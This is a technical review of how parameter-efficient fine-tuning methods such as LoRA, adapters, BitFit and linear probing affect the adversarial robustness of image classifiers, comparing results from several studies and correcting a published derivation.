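Li and colleagues started from ViT-Base, a Transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, pretrained on 14 million images from ImageNet-21k. They adapted it with full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit, adapters, LoRA, Compacter and IA3. The last five are parameter-efficient methods, and each trained at most 4% of the weights. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), Caltech-256 (objects in 256 classes), CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds).

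Li and colleagues used a white-box PGD attack with 15 steps of 0.25/255 and a budget of 1/255. They attacked each model throughout training: every 50 steps up to training step 700, every 1,000 steps up to step 3,000 and every 6,000 steps after that. The study covers 231 models and about 2,100 evaluations. It tested seven methods on five datasets and, separately, on six image styles. That makes 77 combinations, so there were probably three runs of each.

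On Caltech-256, models tuned with BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Their robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the time training converged. It fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with the other two. Stopping near step 400 would have more than doubled the final robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by perhaps ten points. Robust accuracy depended more on when training stopped than on which of the four methods was used.

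This makes it hard to compare studies that test only finished models. If one study trains LoRA for three epochs and full fine-tuning for twenty, LoRA may look more robust only because it stopped earlier. Even with the same number of steps, the amount of training differs because the methods use different learning rates. On Caltech-256, the learning rate was 0.0005 for LoRA, 0.0001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for BitFit.

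Robust accuracy rises early on because the new output layer starts out random. The model gets almost everything wrong at first, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. To explain the later fall, Li and colleagues draw on earlier work about non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by small pixel changes. They suggest that the pretrained features are fairly robust and that the model picks up less robust ones as it fits the new dataset.

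This can't be the whole explanation, because they report the same rise and fall for all seven methods, including linear probing. A linear probe learns no new features, so its robustness can fall only because the output layer starts to rely more on fragile features the model already had.

### The area under the Pareto frontier

To compare whole training runs, Li and colleagues plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures. These form the Pareto frontier, the best available trade-offs between the two. The area enclosed by extending the frontier to the axes is larger when the trade-offs are better.

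Suppose a run has two checkpoints on its frontier, one with 85% clean and 25% robust accuracy and a later one with 90% and 10%. The area is about 0.22. The later checkpoint alone would give 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so most of the area comes from a model that exists only briefly during training. These are the areas for all seven methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
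|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit is the only method that does better than full fine-tuning on all five datasets. Compacter has the largest area on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs but falls below full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. LoRA does better than full fine-tuning on four datasets and worse on Caltech-256, while adapters do better on two, worse on two and the same on one. The number of trained weights doesn't explain this pattern, because linear probing trains the fewest and comes last on three of the five datasets. When Li and colleagues varied LoRA's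 rank from 1 to 20 and changed the width of the adapters, the robustness of the final models did not consistently follow the number of trained weights either.

The published text overstates some of these results. The text and abstract both put Compacter's area on Caltech-256 at 57.5% above the average of the seven methods, but the areas in the table give 24%. The 57.5% figure is for Stanford Dogs. The text also swaps BitFit's leads over the average, which are 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. Finally, it describes full fine-tuning as underperforming on all datasets, but full fine-tuning ranks fourth of seven on Caltech-256, ahead of LoRA and adapters.

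Small differences in area may not mean much. The areas are reported without standard deviations, and two values printed as 0.04 and 0.05 could be almost equal before rounding. Attacks were also sparse after step 700, so a method that peaked at step 1,400 would lose some of its area. Li and colleagues ran the attacks on test images, so the best checkpoints on the frontier are selected and evaluated on the same images. A user would have to choose the stopping point on separate validation images and would probably do slightly worse.

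The ranking also changes when robustness means accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image rather than resistance to attack. Li and colleagues trained models on one style, such as sketches, and tested them on five others. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy, averaging 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles levelled off during training instead of falling sharply.

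### Does a linear model explain the advantage?

Li and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which updating more weights makes a classifier more fragile. An input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one robust feature, and $d$ weak features drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. A larger $\eta$ makes each weak feature more predictive of the label. The pretrained classifier gives the robust feature zero weight and each weak feature a weight of $1/d$. Tuning adds $1/d$ to $k$ of the weak features' weights, and full fine-tuning is the case $k = d$.

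The classifier sums the weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. According to the derivation, the total times $y$ has mean $\eta(d+k)/d$ and variance $(d+k)/d^2$. A normal variable is positive 99% of the time if its mean is at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}}.$$

This bound falls as $k$ grows. Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning can reach high accuracy with features only weakly related to the label, which makes the model more vulnerable.

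The variance is wrong, however. The derivation treats the $k$ updated features as if they were new, independent features, when they are the same features counted twice. Each updated feature has a weight of $2/d$ and contributes $4/d^2$ to the variance, while each of the other $d-k$ contributes $1/d^2$. The correct variance and bound are

$$\frac{4k + (d-k)}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}, \qquad \eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

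With 100 weak features, the two bounds are:

| Weights updated | Published bound on $\eta$ | Corrected bound on $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| 33 | 0.202 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.233 |

The corrected bound is the same after full fine-tuning as before any tuning, because full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight. This doubles the total but never changes its sign, so the tuned and untuned classifiers make the same decision on every input, including every adversarial example.

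It is also possible to work out robustness directly. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst shift lowers the mean of every weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta - \varepsilon$ in the direction of the label, so robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\eta-\varepsilon)(d+k)}{\sqrt{d+3k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With $d = 100$, $\eta = 0.233$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 90.8% both for the pretrained classifier and after full fine-tuning. With a third of the weights updated it is 89.5%, slightly lower, because uneven weights make the total noisier relative to its mean.

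The ICCV 2025 version of the paper contains the same derivation as the preprint. The error doesn't affect the measured results, but it removes the theoretical reason to expect full fine-tuning to do worse. Even a correct derivation probably wouldn't have provided such a reason, because the model gives the robust feature no weight under any kind of tuning and so can't represent a shift from robust features to fragile ones.

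### An earlier comparison without full fine-tuning

Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, had already compared several of these methods on a similar backbone, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They used VTAB-1K, which has 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, and tested on 500 images per task. They attacked the models with FGSM and five-step PGD, using a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.55/255. They included linear probing but not full fine-tuning, so their results only allow comparisons among methods that tune few parameters.

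The table gives averages over the 19 tasks. Visual prompt tuning adds trained vectors to the sequence of image patches. Serial adapters process a layer's output, while parallel adapters (a design called AdaptFormer) run alongside part of the layer.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Points lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 56.3 | 23.0 | 33.3 | 59% |
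| Visual prompt tuning, 20 vectors | 59.5 | 25.3 | 34.2 | 57% |
| Serial adapters | 67.4 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 54% |
| Parallel adapters | 68.7 | 31.0 | 37.7 | 55% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 67.7 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 53% |

Linear probing loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy under attack, so Ruan and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust method, but it also starts with the lowest accuracy. On the group of tasks that involve counting objects or judging their position, linear probing falls from 35.9% to 5.1%, losing 86% of its accuracy, while LoRA falls from 55.1% to 18.9%, losing 66%. By both robust accuracy and attack success rate, linear probing is the least robust of the five methods and LoRA is the most robust, although LoRA's lead over serial adapters is small enough to be sampling error.

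Training more weights helped some methods and hurt others. Lengthening the prompt from 10 to 200 vectors raised accuracy under PGD from 20.7% to 29.0%, and increasing LoRA's rank from 4 to 64 raised it from 30.8% to 33.6%. But widening the serial adapters from 4 to 64 features lowered it from 31.9% to 25.8%. The adapters' clean accuracy also fell by about ten points, so the widest ones may simply have trained badly on 1,000 images.

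All of these robust accuracies are probably too high. On VTAB-1K's four specialised tasks, which use satellite and medical images, every method scored higher under five steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. LoRA, for instance, scored 40.3% under PGD and 36.1% under FGSM. A working PGD attack should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM, so this one was far from the worst case. The weak attack may partly explain why these models kept 23% to 32% accuracy at 2.55/255, while the models of Li and colleagues kept only about 10% on Caltech-256 at 1/255.

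### Attacks prepared on the public backbone

Other researchers have tested larger budgets, but with an attacker who has less information. Many image classifiers start from a backbone that anyone can download. An attacker who can't see the tuned model can prepare adversarial examples on the public copy and hope they transfer. Parameter-efficient tuning leaves most of the public weights unchanged, so these examples ought to work better against models tuned this way than against fully fine-tuned ones.

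Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested this with three public backbones, each tuned on ImageNet with either rank-8 LoRA or full fine-tuning. One attack doesn't use the classification task and instead shifts the backbone's features as far as possible from their original direction. The other targets a classifier made of the original backbone and a linear output layer. Both change each pixel value by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the typical change is about 2.5 levels. The table gives accuracy on ten ImageNet classes.

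| Backbone | Attack target | Untuned backbone | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | classifier | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | classifier | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | classifier | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

The gap is far larger than any in the white-box studies, and it favours full fine-tuning. However, it mostly measures how far tuning has moved a model from the public copy, not how close its decision boundaries are to the images. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where adversarial examples made on an undefended copy barely hurt a network that lost half its accuracy to a direct attack. Pulfer and colleagues did not attack the fully fine-tuned models directly, and their results give no evidence that those models would withstand such an attack.

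A stronger transfer attack can remove most of the advantage. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tuned ViT-Base models from three kinds of pretraining on ten datasets. They then attacked the tuned models with examples prepared on the public backbones, at a budget of 10/255. PAP applies one fixed change to every image, NRDM distorts the features at a fixed layer, and the paper's own method, DTA, searches for the layers that are easiest to disrupt. The table gives the average percentage of test images that the models misclassified, including any they would have misclassified without an attack.

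| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| NRDM | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| DTA | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

LoRA's disadvantage shrinks from 12.5 points under PAP to 2.1 under DTA, partly because error rates under DTA can't go much higher. On CIFAR-10 with an MAE backbone, DTA made all three kinds of model wrong about 90% of the time, as often as random guessing among ten classes.

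The gap remains wide in some cases, though. With a DINO backbone on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DTA caused errors on 37% of images after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. With the supervised AugReg backbone, full fine-tuning did slightly worse: its average error rate was 96.4%, compared with 95.8% for LoRA and 95.2% for AdaptFormer.

Fully fine-tuned MAE models kept at least 77% accuracy under the attacks of Pulfer and colleagues but only about 5% under those of Zheng and colleagues. The size of the pixel changes may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues used steps about as large as the budget or half as large, so most pixels probably changed by close to ten levels, about four times the typical change in the attacks of Pulfer and colleagues. The tuning data also differed. Pulfer and colleagues used ImageNet, which is far larger than most of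 the ten datasets Zheng and colleagues used, and tuning on it may have moved the weights further from the public copy.

### Why a difference at 1/255 can vanish at 8/255

For each image that a model classifies correctly, there is a smallest budget at which an attacker can change the answer. Let $m$ be the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class, and let $g$ be the gradient of this gap with respect to the pixels. For small changes, an attacker who moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction lowers the gap by about $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. The answer changes at roughly

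$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{m}{\|g\|_1}.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the effects of many tiny changes add up and $\varepsilon^*$ can be very small. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its $\varepsilon^*$ is larger than the budget.

Suppose that $\varepsilon^*$ is typically around 0.5/255 for one model and around 0.9/255 for another. At 1/255, the second model will keep noticeably more correct answers, because more of its images have an $\varepsilon^*$ above 1/255. At 8/255, both models score close to zero, because nearly every image has an $\varepsilon^*$ far below 8/255. The test then no longer shows that fooling the second model takes a larger change.

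On Caltech-256, if clean accuracy was about 80% at the robustness peak, roughly 31% of the correct answers survived the attack at 1/255. At convergence, about 11% did. If each further 1/255 overturned the same proportion of the remaining answers, the model from the peak would give fewer than one correct answer in 10,000 images at 8/255, and the converged model almost none. Real models need not follow this curve, but a direct attack on a standard backbone can reduce accuracy to zero. Pulfer and colleagues attacked a model with a linear output layer on a frozen DINOv2 backbone at up to 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.0%.

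Tuning methods can also be difficult to tell apart at a small perturbation budget if the task is hard enough. Li and colleagues also tuned models on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes, but robust accuracy stayed below about 5% even at 1/255, and they could not separate the methods.

Comparisons of undefended models are therefore more informative if they report robust accuracy at several budgets around 1/255, or the median $\varepsilon^*$, rather than only robust accuracy at 8/255. Differences at 1/255 offer little protection in deployment, because an attacker who can change a pixel by one level can usually change it by eight, and most people would still not notice.

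## Does a frozen backbone keep the robustness acquired in pretraining?

Every model in the previous section started from a standard backbone, which has almost no robustness at a budget of 8/255. Freezing a robust backbone preserves part of its robustness if the user trains only a linear output layer (linear probing) and the old features suit the new task. LoRA, adapters and prompts also leave the old weights frozen, but models tuned with them on clean data lose most of the robustness, much as fully fine-tuned models do. Adversarial training on the new task restores it, and the methods other than linear probing then reach fairly similar robustness on most datasets.

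### What freezing guarantees

A linear probe scores each class by multiplying the backbone's features $\phi(x)$ by that class's weight vector $w$ and adding a bias $b$. The gap between the correct class $y$ and another class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)^{\top}\phi(x) + b_y - b_j.$$

Suppose no attack within the budget can move the features of $x$ by more than a distance $t$. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

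$$|m_j(x+\delta) - m_j(x)| \le t\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2.$$

The prediction can't change as long as every gap is larger than its bound. Training the output layer changes $w$ and $b$ but not $\phi$, so $t$ doesn't change.

For example, a classifier with two features might have the weight vectors (2, 1) for "cat" and (−1, −3) for "dog", with equal biases. The difference between the vectors is (3, 4), which has length 5. A cat photograph with features (1, 0.5) has a gap of 3 + 2 = 5 between the two scores. If an attack can move the features by at most $t$ = 0.8, it can lower the gap by at most 4, and the answer is still "cat". If $t$ is 1.2, the gap could fall by 6, to −1, and the answer could flip. Multiplying all the output weights by ten would multiply both the gap and the bound by ten, so the classifier would be more confident but no safer. Its robustness to the attack depends on the gap divided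 by the length of the difference, which is the distance from the features to the decision boundary, here 1.

Freezing the backbone neither makes $t$ small nor puts the new classes far apart. With a standard backbone, $t$ is large, which is why Pulfer and colleagues could fool a linear probe on DINOv2 almost every time. If the features of two bird photographs from different species are 0.3 apart, any flat boundary between them passes within 0.15 of at least one, so a $t$ of 0.8 is far too large for robustness.

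Adversarial pretraining limits changes in the old output layer's scores rather than limiting $t$ directly, and those scores may not depend on every direction in which the features can move. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but the differences between the weight vectors of ImageNet's 1,000 classes span at most 999 directions. The features could therefore move along at least 1,049 other directions without changing the gaps between the old scores, and a new output layer might rely on those directions.

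### Why changes inside the network void the guarantee

LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all replace $\phi$ with a different function, so the old $t$ no longer applies. For example, a frozen layer with the weights $W_0 = (1 \;\; 0)$ passes on its first input and ignores the second. A LoRA update $BA = (0 \;\; 10)$ has rank 1 and changes the output from $x_1$ to $x_1 + 10x_2$. An attack that changes $x_2$ by 0.1 had no effect on the layer's output before the update, but now changes it by 1. Removing the update restores the robust layer, but the deployed model uses the sum $W_0 + BA$. Full fine-tuning can produce the same layer, and the robust layer can then be restored only if the user kept a copy of the old weights.

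An adapter can do the same damage, because it adds its own output to the frozen layer's features. So can BitFit. Changing a bias doesn't scale the layer's input, but it can activate units that were inactive, and those units may be highly sensitive to small changes in the input.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) suggests that forgetting may matter little under LoRA, because the old weights stay frozen and the new ones hold nothing that training could overwrite. In its tests of LoRA on larger language models, some models lost robustness and others gained it, including Phi-2 and Gemma 2B on a political-bias dataset. The argument holds for the stored weights, but the layer above shows that a model can keep all its old weights and still behave differently.

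A weaker guarantee is available. If tuning moves the features of every input, attacked or not, by at most $s$, then an attack can move the new features by at most

$$t' \le t + 2s.$$

The attack contributes $t$ to the bound, and tuning contributes at most $s$ for each of the two inputs, clean and attacked. By this bound, a user could update every weight and still keep the robustness, as long as the features stay close to their pretrained values.

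### Robust backbones tuned on clean data

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested which layers of a network hold its robustness. They took the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, reset its last block and retrained that block on clean images with the rest frozen. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three and so on. Robust accuracy held steady or rose slightly when they retrained only the final layers, but it dropped suddenly as they unfroze more of the network.

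They then kept the backbones frozen and trained only a linear output layer on new datasets, again using clean images. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the first two rows and 5/255 for the others.

| Source and target | Standard backbone, clean | Standard backbone, PGD | Robust backbone, clean | Robust backbone, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 83.05 | 0.00 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
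| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 49.66 | 0.00 | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.49 | 0.01 | 88.33 | 22.66 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 72.84 | 0.05 | 68.88 | 15.21 |

Only part of the robustness carried over. On ImageNet, the robust network classified 59% of clean images correctly and about 27% under attack, so nearly half of its correct answers stayed correct. After transfer to CIFAR-10, only about a quarter stayed correct. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from scratch scored 53.1% under the same attack.

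One of their comparisons makes transfer look better than it was. They split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes, averaged the results of transferring to each, and concluded that transfer matched the clean accuracy of adversarial training on all 100 classes. But choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100, so the scores aren't comparable.

Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with small networks of varying depth. On a standard backbone, five hidden layers seemed to raise accuracy under PGD from zero to 6.6%, but an attack whose loss doesn't flatten out when the model is very confident brought it back to 0.00%. The extra layers had only weakened the gradients that PGD follows. On a robust backbone, accuracy under the second attack held up as layers were added, so a nonlinear classifier on top of frozen features can be robust even though the linear bound doesn't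 cover it.

Their last experiment is relevant to the weaker guarantee. They updated every weight on clean CIFAR-10 images and penalized the distance between the new features and those of the robust CIFAR-100 backbone.

| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
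| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| Frozen backbone, linear probing | 72.05 | 17.70 |

With a weight of 0.005, the fully tuned model was as robust as the frozen one and 7 points more accurate on clean images. Unlike the other models, the linear probe also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so the clean accuracies aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the results suggest that robustness depends on preserving the features, and that freezing the weights is only one way to do that.

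Freezing only part of the backbone preserves less robustness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained a ResNet-50 adversarially on three tasks that need no labels, such as predicting an image's rotation. They froze the first three blocks and trained the rest on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under PGD was between 2.7% and 18.2%, depending on the pretraining task. When they tuned every block on clean images, it was 0.00% for all three tasks.

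### LoRA and adapters on a robust backbone

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compare tuning methods most directly, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They used two image Transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, each in a standard version and a robust version that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which avoids a weakness of several text studies. LoRA had rank 16, and visual prompt tuning added ten vectors to every layer.

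The table gives Swin-B's accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. "Clean" and "adversarial" refer to the images used for tuning.

| Method | CIFAR-10: standard backbone, adversarial | CIFAR-10: robust backbone, clean | CIFAR-10: robust backbone, adversarial | Caltech-256: standard backbone, adversarial | Caltech-256: robust backbone, clean | Caltech-256: robust backbone, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
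| Full fine-tuning | 51.79 | 0.92 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 0.16 | 49.13 |
| Adapters | 32.83 | 4.26 | 55.70 | 10.27 | 3.90 | 52.73 |
| LoRA | 47.67 | 13.51 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 50.25 |
| BitFit | 35.02 | 7.06 | 56.94 | 1.44 | 0.79 | 52.43 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 35.12 | 14.62 | 57.38 | 18.36 | 11.50 | 53.07 |
| Linear probing | 1.62 | 21.91 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 47.10 | 54.47 |

After clean tuning on Caltech-256, the linear probe had 85.0% clean accuracy and 47.1% accuracy under attack. LoRA's clean accuracy was only about two points higher, at 87.2%, but its accuracy under attack was 1.5%, although the model still contained every pretrained weight. ViT-B shows the same pattern on this dataset, with accuracy under attack of 32.7% for linear probing, 6.5% for LoRA and 6.4% for full fine-tuning.

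Linear probing does less well on CIFAR-10. The Swin-B probe was still the most robust model after clean tuning, but it scored 90.3% on clean images, while every other method scored above 98%. On ViT-B, LoRA was slightly more robust than the probe (21.6% against 19.9%) and 8 points more accurate on clean images. LoRA can therefore preserve some robustness, but the method does not guarantee it.

Linear probing on a standard backbone produces almost no robustness, even when the output layer is trained on adversarial examples. A probe on CLIP, a much larger model pretrained on more data, still had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Methods that modify the network's internal layers can add some robustness to a standard backbone, and full fine-tuning added the most in these tests.

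### Prompts in the image itself

Visual prompting leaves the whole network frozen, including its output layer. The user trains a pattern of pixels $p$, adds it to every image, and matches the new classes to some of the old ones. Attacking the prompted model at $x$ therefore means attacking the original network at $x + p$. The model keeps its robustness if the original network is robust at such inputs, which may look quite unlike the photographs it was trained on.

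*Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023) found that prompts trained on a standard network had no robustness, while those trained on robust networks had much more. Prompts work less well as a defence on their own. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) added one trained pattern to every input of a fixed pretrained model. This was ineffective because a single pattern can't counter changes that the attacker tailors to each image. Using a separate pattern for each class doubled robust accuracy.

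### Robust backbones tuned adversarially

If the user can run adversarial training on the new task, the robust backbone is a starting point rather than the only source of robustness. How much the backbone helps seems to depend on how much data the new task has.

In Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, adversarial pretraining had no clear advantage over ordinary pretraining when the whole model was then adversarially tuned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD attack averaged 50.4% after adversarial pretraining and 50.8% after ordinary pretraining on the same tasks, and was 47.2% without pretraining. The gain they report for robust pretraining is therefore mostly a gain over no pretraining. They also pretrained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves, so the backbone brought no robustness from other data.

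The benefit is clearer on smaller datasets. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adversarially tuned every weight of a ResNet-50 from three starting points. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Starting point | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 31.78 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Standard backbone | 39.86 | 19.68 | 13.32 |
| Robust backbone | 48.37 | 26.60 | 19.80 |

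Hua and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they fully fine-tuned Swin-B, starting from a robust backbone added 7 points on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of training images per class, and 14 points on Caltech-256, where they trained on 57 per class.

Hua and colleagues measure the backbone's contribution as the robust accuracy left after clean tuning, and attribute the rest to adversarial tuning. By that measure, adversarial tuning supplies over 99% of the fully fine-tuned Swin-B's robustness on Caltech-256. But the same adversarial tuning gives 34.8% robust accuracy from a standard backbone and 49.1% from a robust one, so the robust backbone clearly matters. Subtraction is a poor way to measure its contribution because clean tuning destroys robustness that adversarial tuning can build on.

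### Does linear probing beat full fine-tuning?

Linear probing beats full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs, two of the five datasets that Hua and colleagues tested. The next table shows results under AutoAttack for Swin-B models that started from the robust backbone and were trained on adversarial examples. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the other three.

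| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs | Average | Average without Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.9 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| BitFit | 52.3 | 31.0 | 65.8 | 46.2 | 67.3 | 52.5 | 48.8 |
| LoRA | 53.0 | 29.0 | 62.8 | 44.7 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 47.4 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 52.3 | 29.7 | 66.3 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
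| Adapters | 50.8 | 29.2 | 66.7 | 40.3 | 68.5 | 51.1 | 46.8 |
| Linear probing | 26.6 | 18.4 | 65.7 | 40.4 | 73.5 | 44.9 | 37.8 |

The four parameter-efficient methods have better averages than full fine-tuning over all five datasets, but worse averages when Stanford Dogs is excluded. Stanford Dogs is an unusual test of transfer because its creators built it from ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet itself has more than a hundred dog-breed classes. The backbone had already learned to tell dog breeds apart under attack, perhaps from some of the same images. A linear layer therefore needs to do little more than pick out the right classes, while full fine-tuning can damage features that were already close to ideal.

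Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Hua and colleagues report both PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255 on three datasets. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered linear probing's accuracy by 7 to 15 points but full fine-tuning's by only 4 to 5. On Stanford Dogs, the probe fell from 45.5% to 30.9%, below all four parameter-efficient methods but still above full fine-tuning's 20.1%. PGD therefore overstates linear probing's robustness, and the 47.1% that the clean-tuned probe kept on Caltech-256 is probably too high as well. The probe's 5-point lead over full fine-tuning on adversarially tuned Caltech-256 models at 8/255 might disappear under AutoAttack.

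The backbone's training budget explains part of this. Hua and colleagues point out that the backbone was trained at 4/255, so it wasn't prepared for larger perturbations, and a linear layer can't compensate for that. Pretraining with a larger budget may also help full fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues raised the pretraining budget of the TWINS backbone from 1/255 to 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 26.0% to 28.6%.

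There is a cheap way to predict whether linear probing will do well. Hua and colleagues compared clean-tuned models by

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of linear probing} - \text{accuracy of full fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of full fine-tuning}},$$

and adversarially tuned models by the same formula with robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, the ViT-B probe was 3.5% more accurate than full fine-tuning after clean tuning and 31% more robust after adversarial tuning. On CIFAR-10 it was 8% less accurate and 31% less robust. Over 51 models the two measures had a correlation of 0.90. However, the calculation pairs every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned model on the same dataset, so the points aren't independent. In effect the evidence is five datasets.

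### Starting from an adversarially trained output layer

A new output layer normally starts with random weights, so early in training it sends large and mostly meaningless gradients back into the backbone. These can damage robust features before the layer has learned to use them. To prevent this, Hua and colleagues propose robust linear initialization (RoLI), which first freezes the robust backbone and adversarially trains only the output layer. Adversarial training then continues from that layer with full fine-tuning, LoRA or another method.

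RoLI raised average accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points over the four methods tested, but full fine-tuning gained by far the most.

| Method | Average, random start | Average, RoLI | Without Dogs, random start | Without Dogs, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 48.3 | 57.0 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| LoRA | 50.6 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| BitFit | 52.5 | 53.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| Adapters | 51.1 | 52.4 | 46.8 | 46.7 |

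On some datasets the second stage barely changed the model. LoRA and BitFit with RoLI each scored 65.7% on Caltech-256, the same as the linear probe, and their clean accuracies were within 0.01 points of the probe's. On Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning after RoLI matched the probe's clean accuracy and its AutoAttack scores at both budgets. The improvement there comes from keeping the linear probe almost unchanged. On Caltech-256, however, full fine-tuning raised the score to 70.4%.

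Hua and colleagues write that they set both LoRA matrices to zero before the second stage. The gradient of $B$ is proportional to $A$ and the gradient of $A$ is proportional to $B$, so if both start at zero, neither can ever change. Yet on CIFAR-10, LoRA with RoLI scored 53.9% against the probe's 26.6%, so the LoRA update must have learned something, and the actual setup probably differed from the description. Setting only $B$ to zero, as LoRA normally does, would be enough to make the model start out identical to the probe.

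RoLI is slow because it requires two rounds of adversarial training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tried replacing PGD with the faster single-step FGSM on Stanford Dogs, with full fine-tuning in the second stage. The choice of attack made no significant difference in the first stage, which trains the output layer, but PGD gave slightly higher robustness in the second. A user could therefore use FGSM in the first stage to avoid most of the computation there without losing much robustness.

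### Other ways to preserve robustness during full fine-tuning

Penalizing changes to the original features worked for Shafahi and colleagues when they tuned on clean images, but not when Liu and colleagues combined the same kind of penalty with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Liu and colleagues suggest that the penalty is too strict and stops the model from learning the new task.

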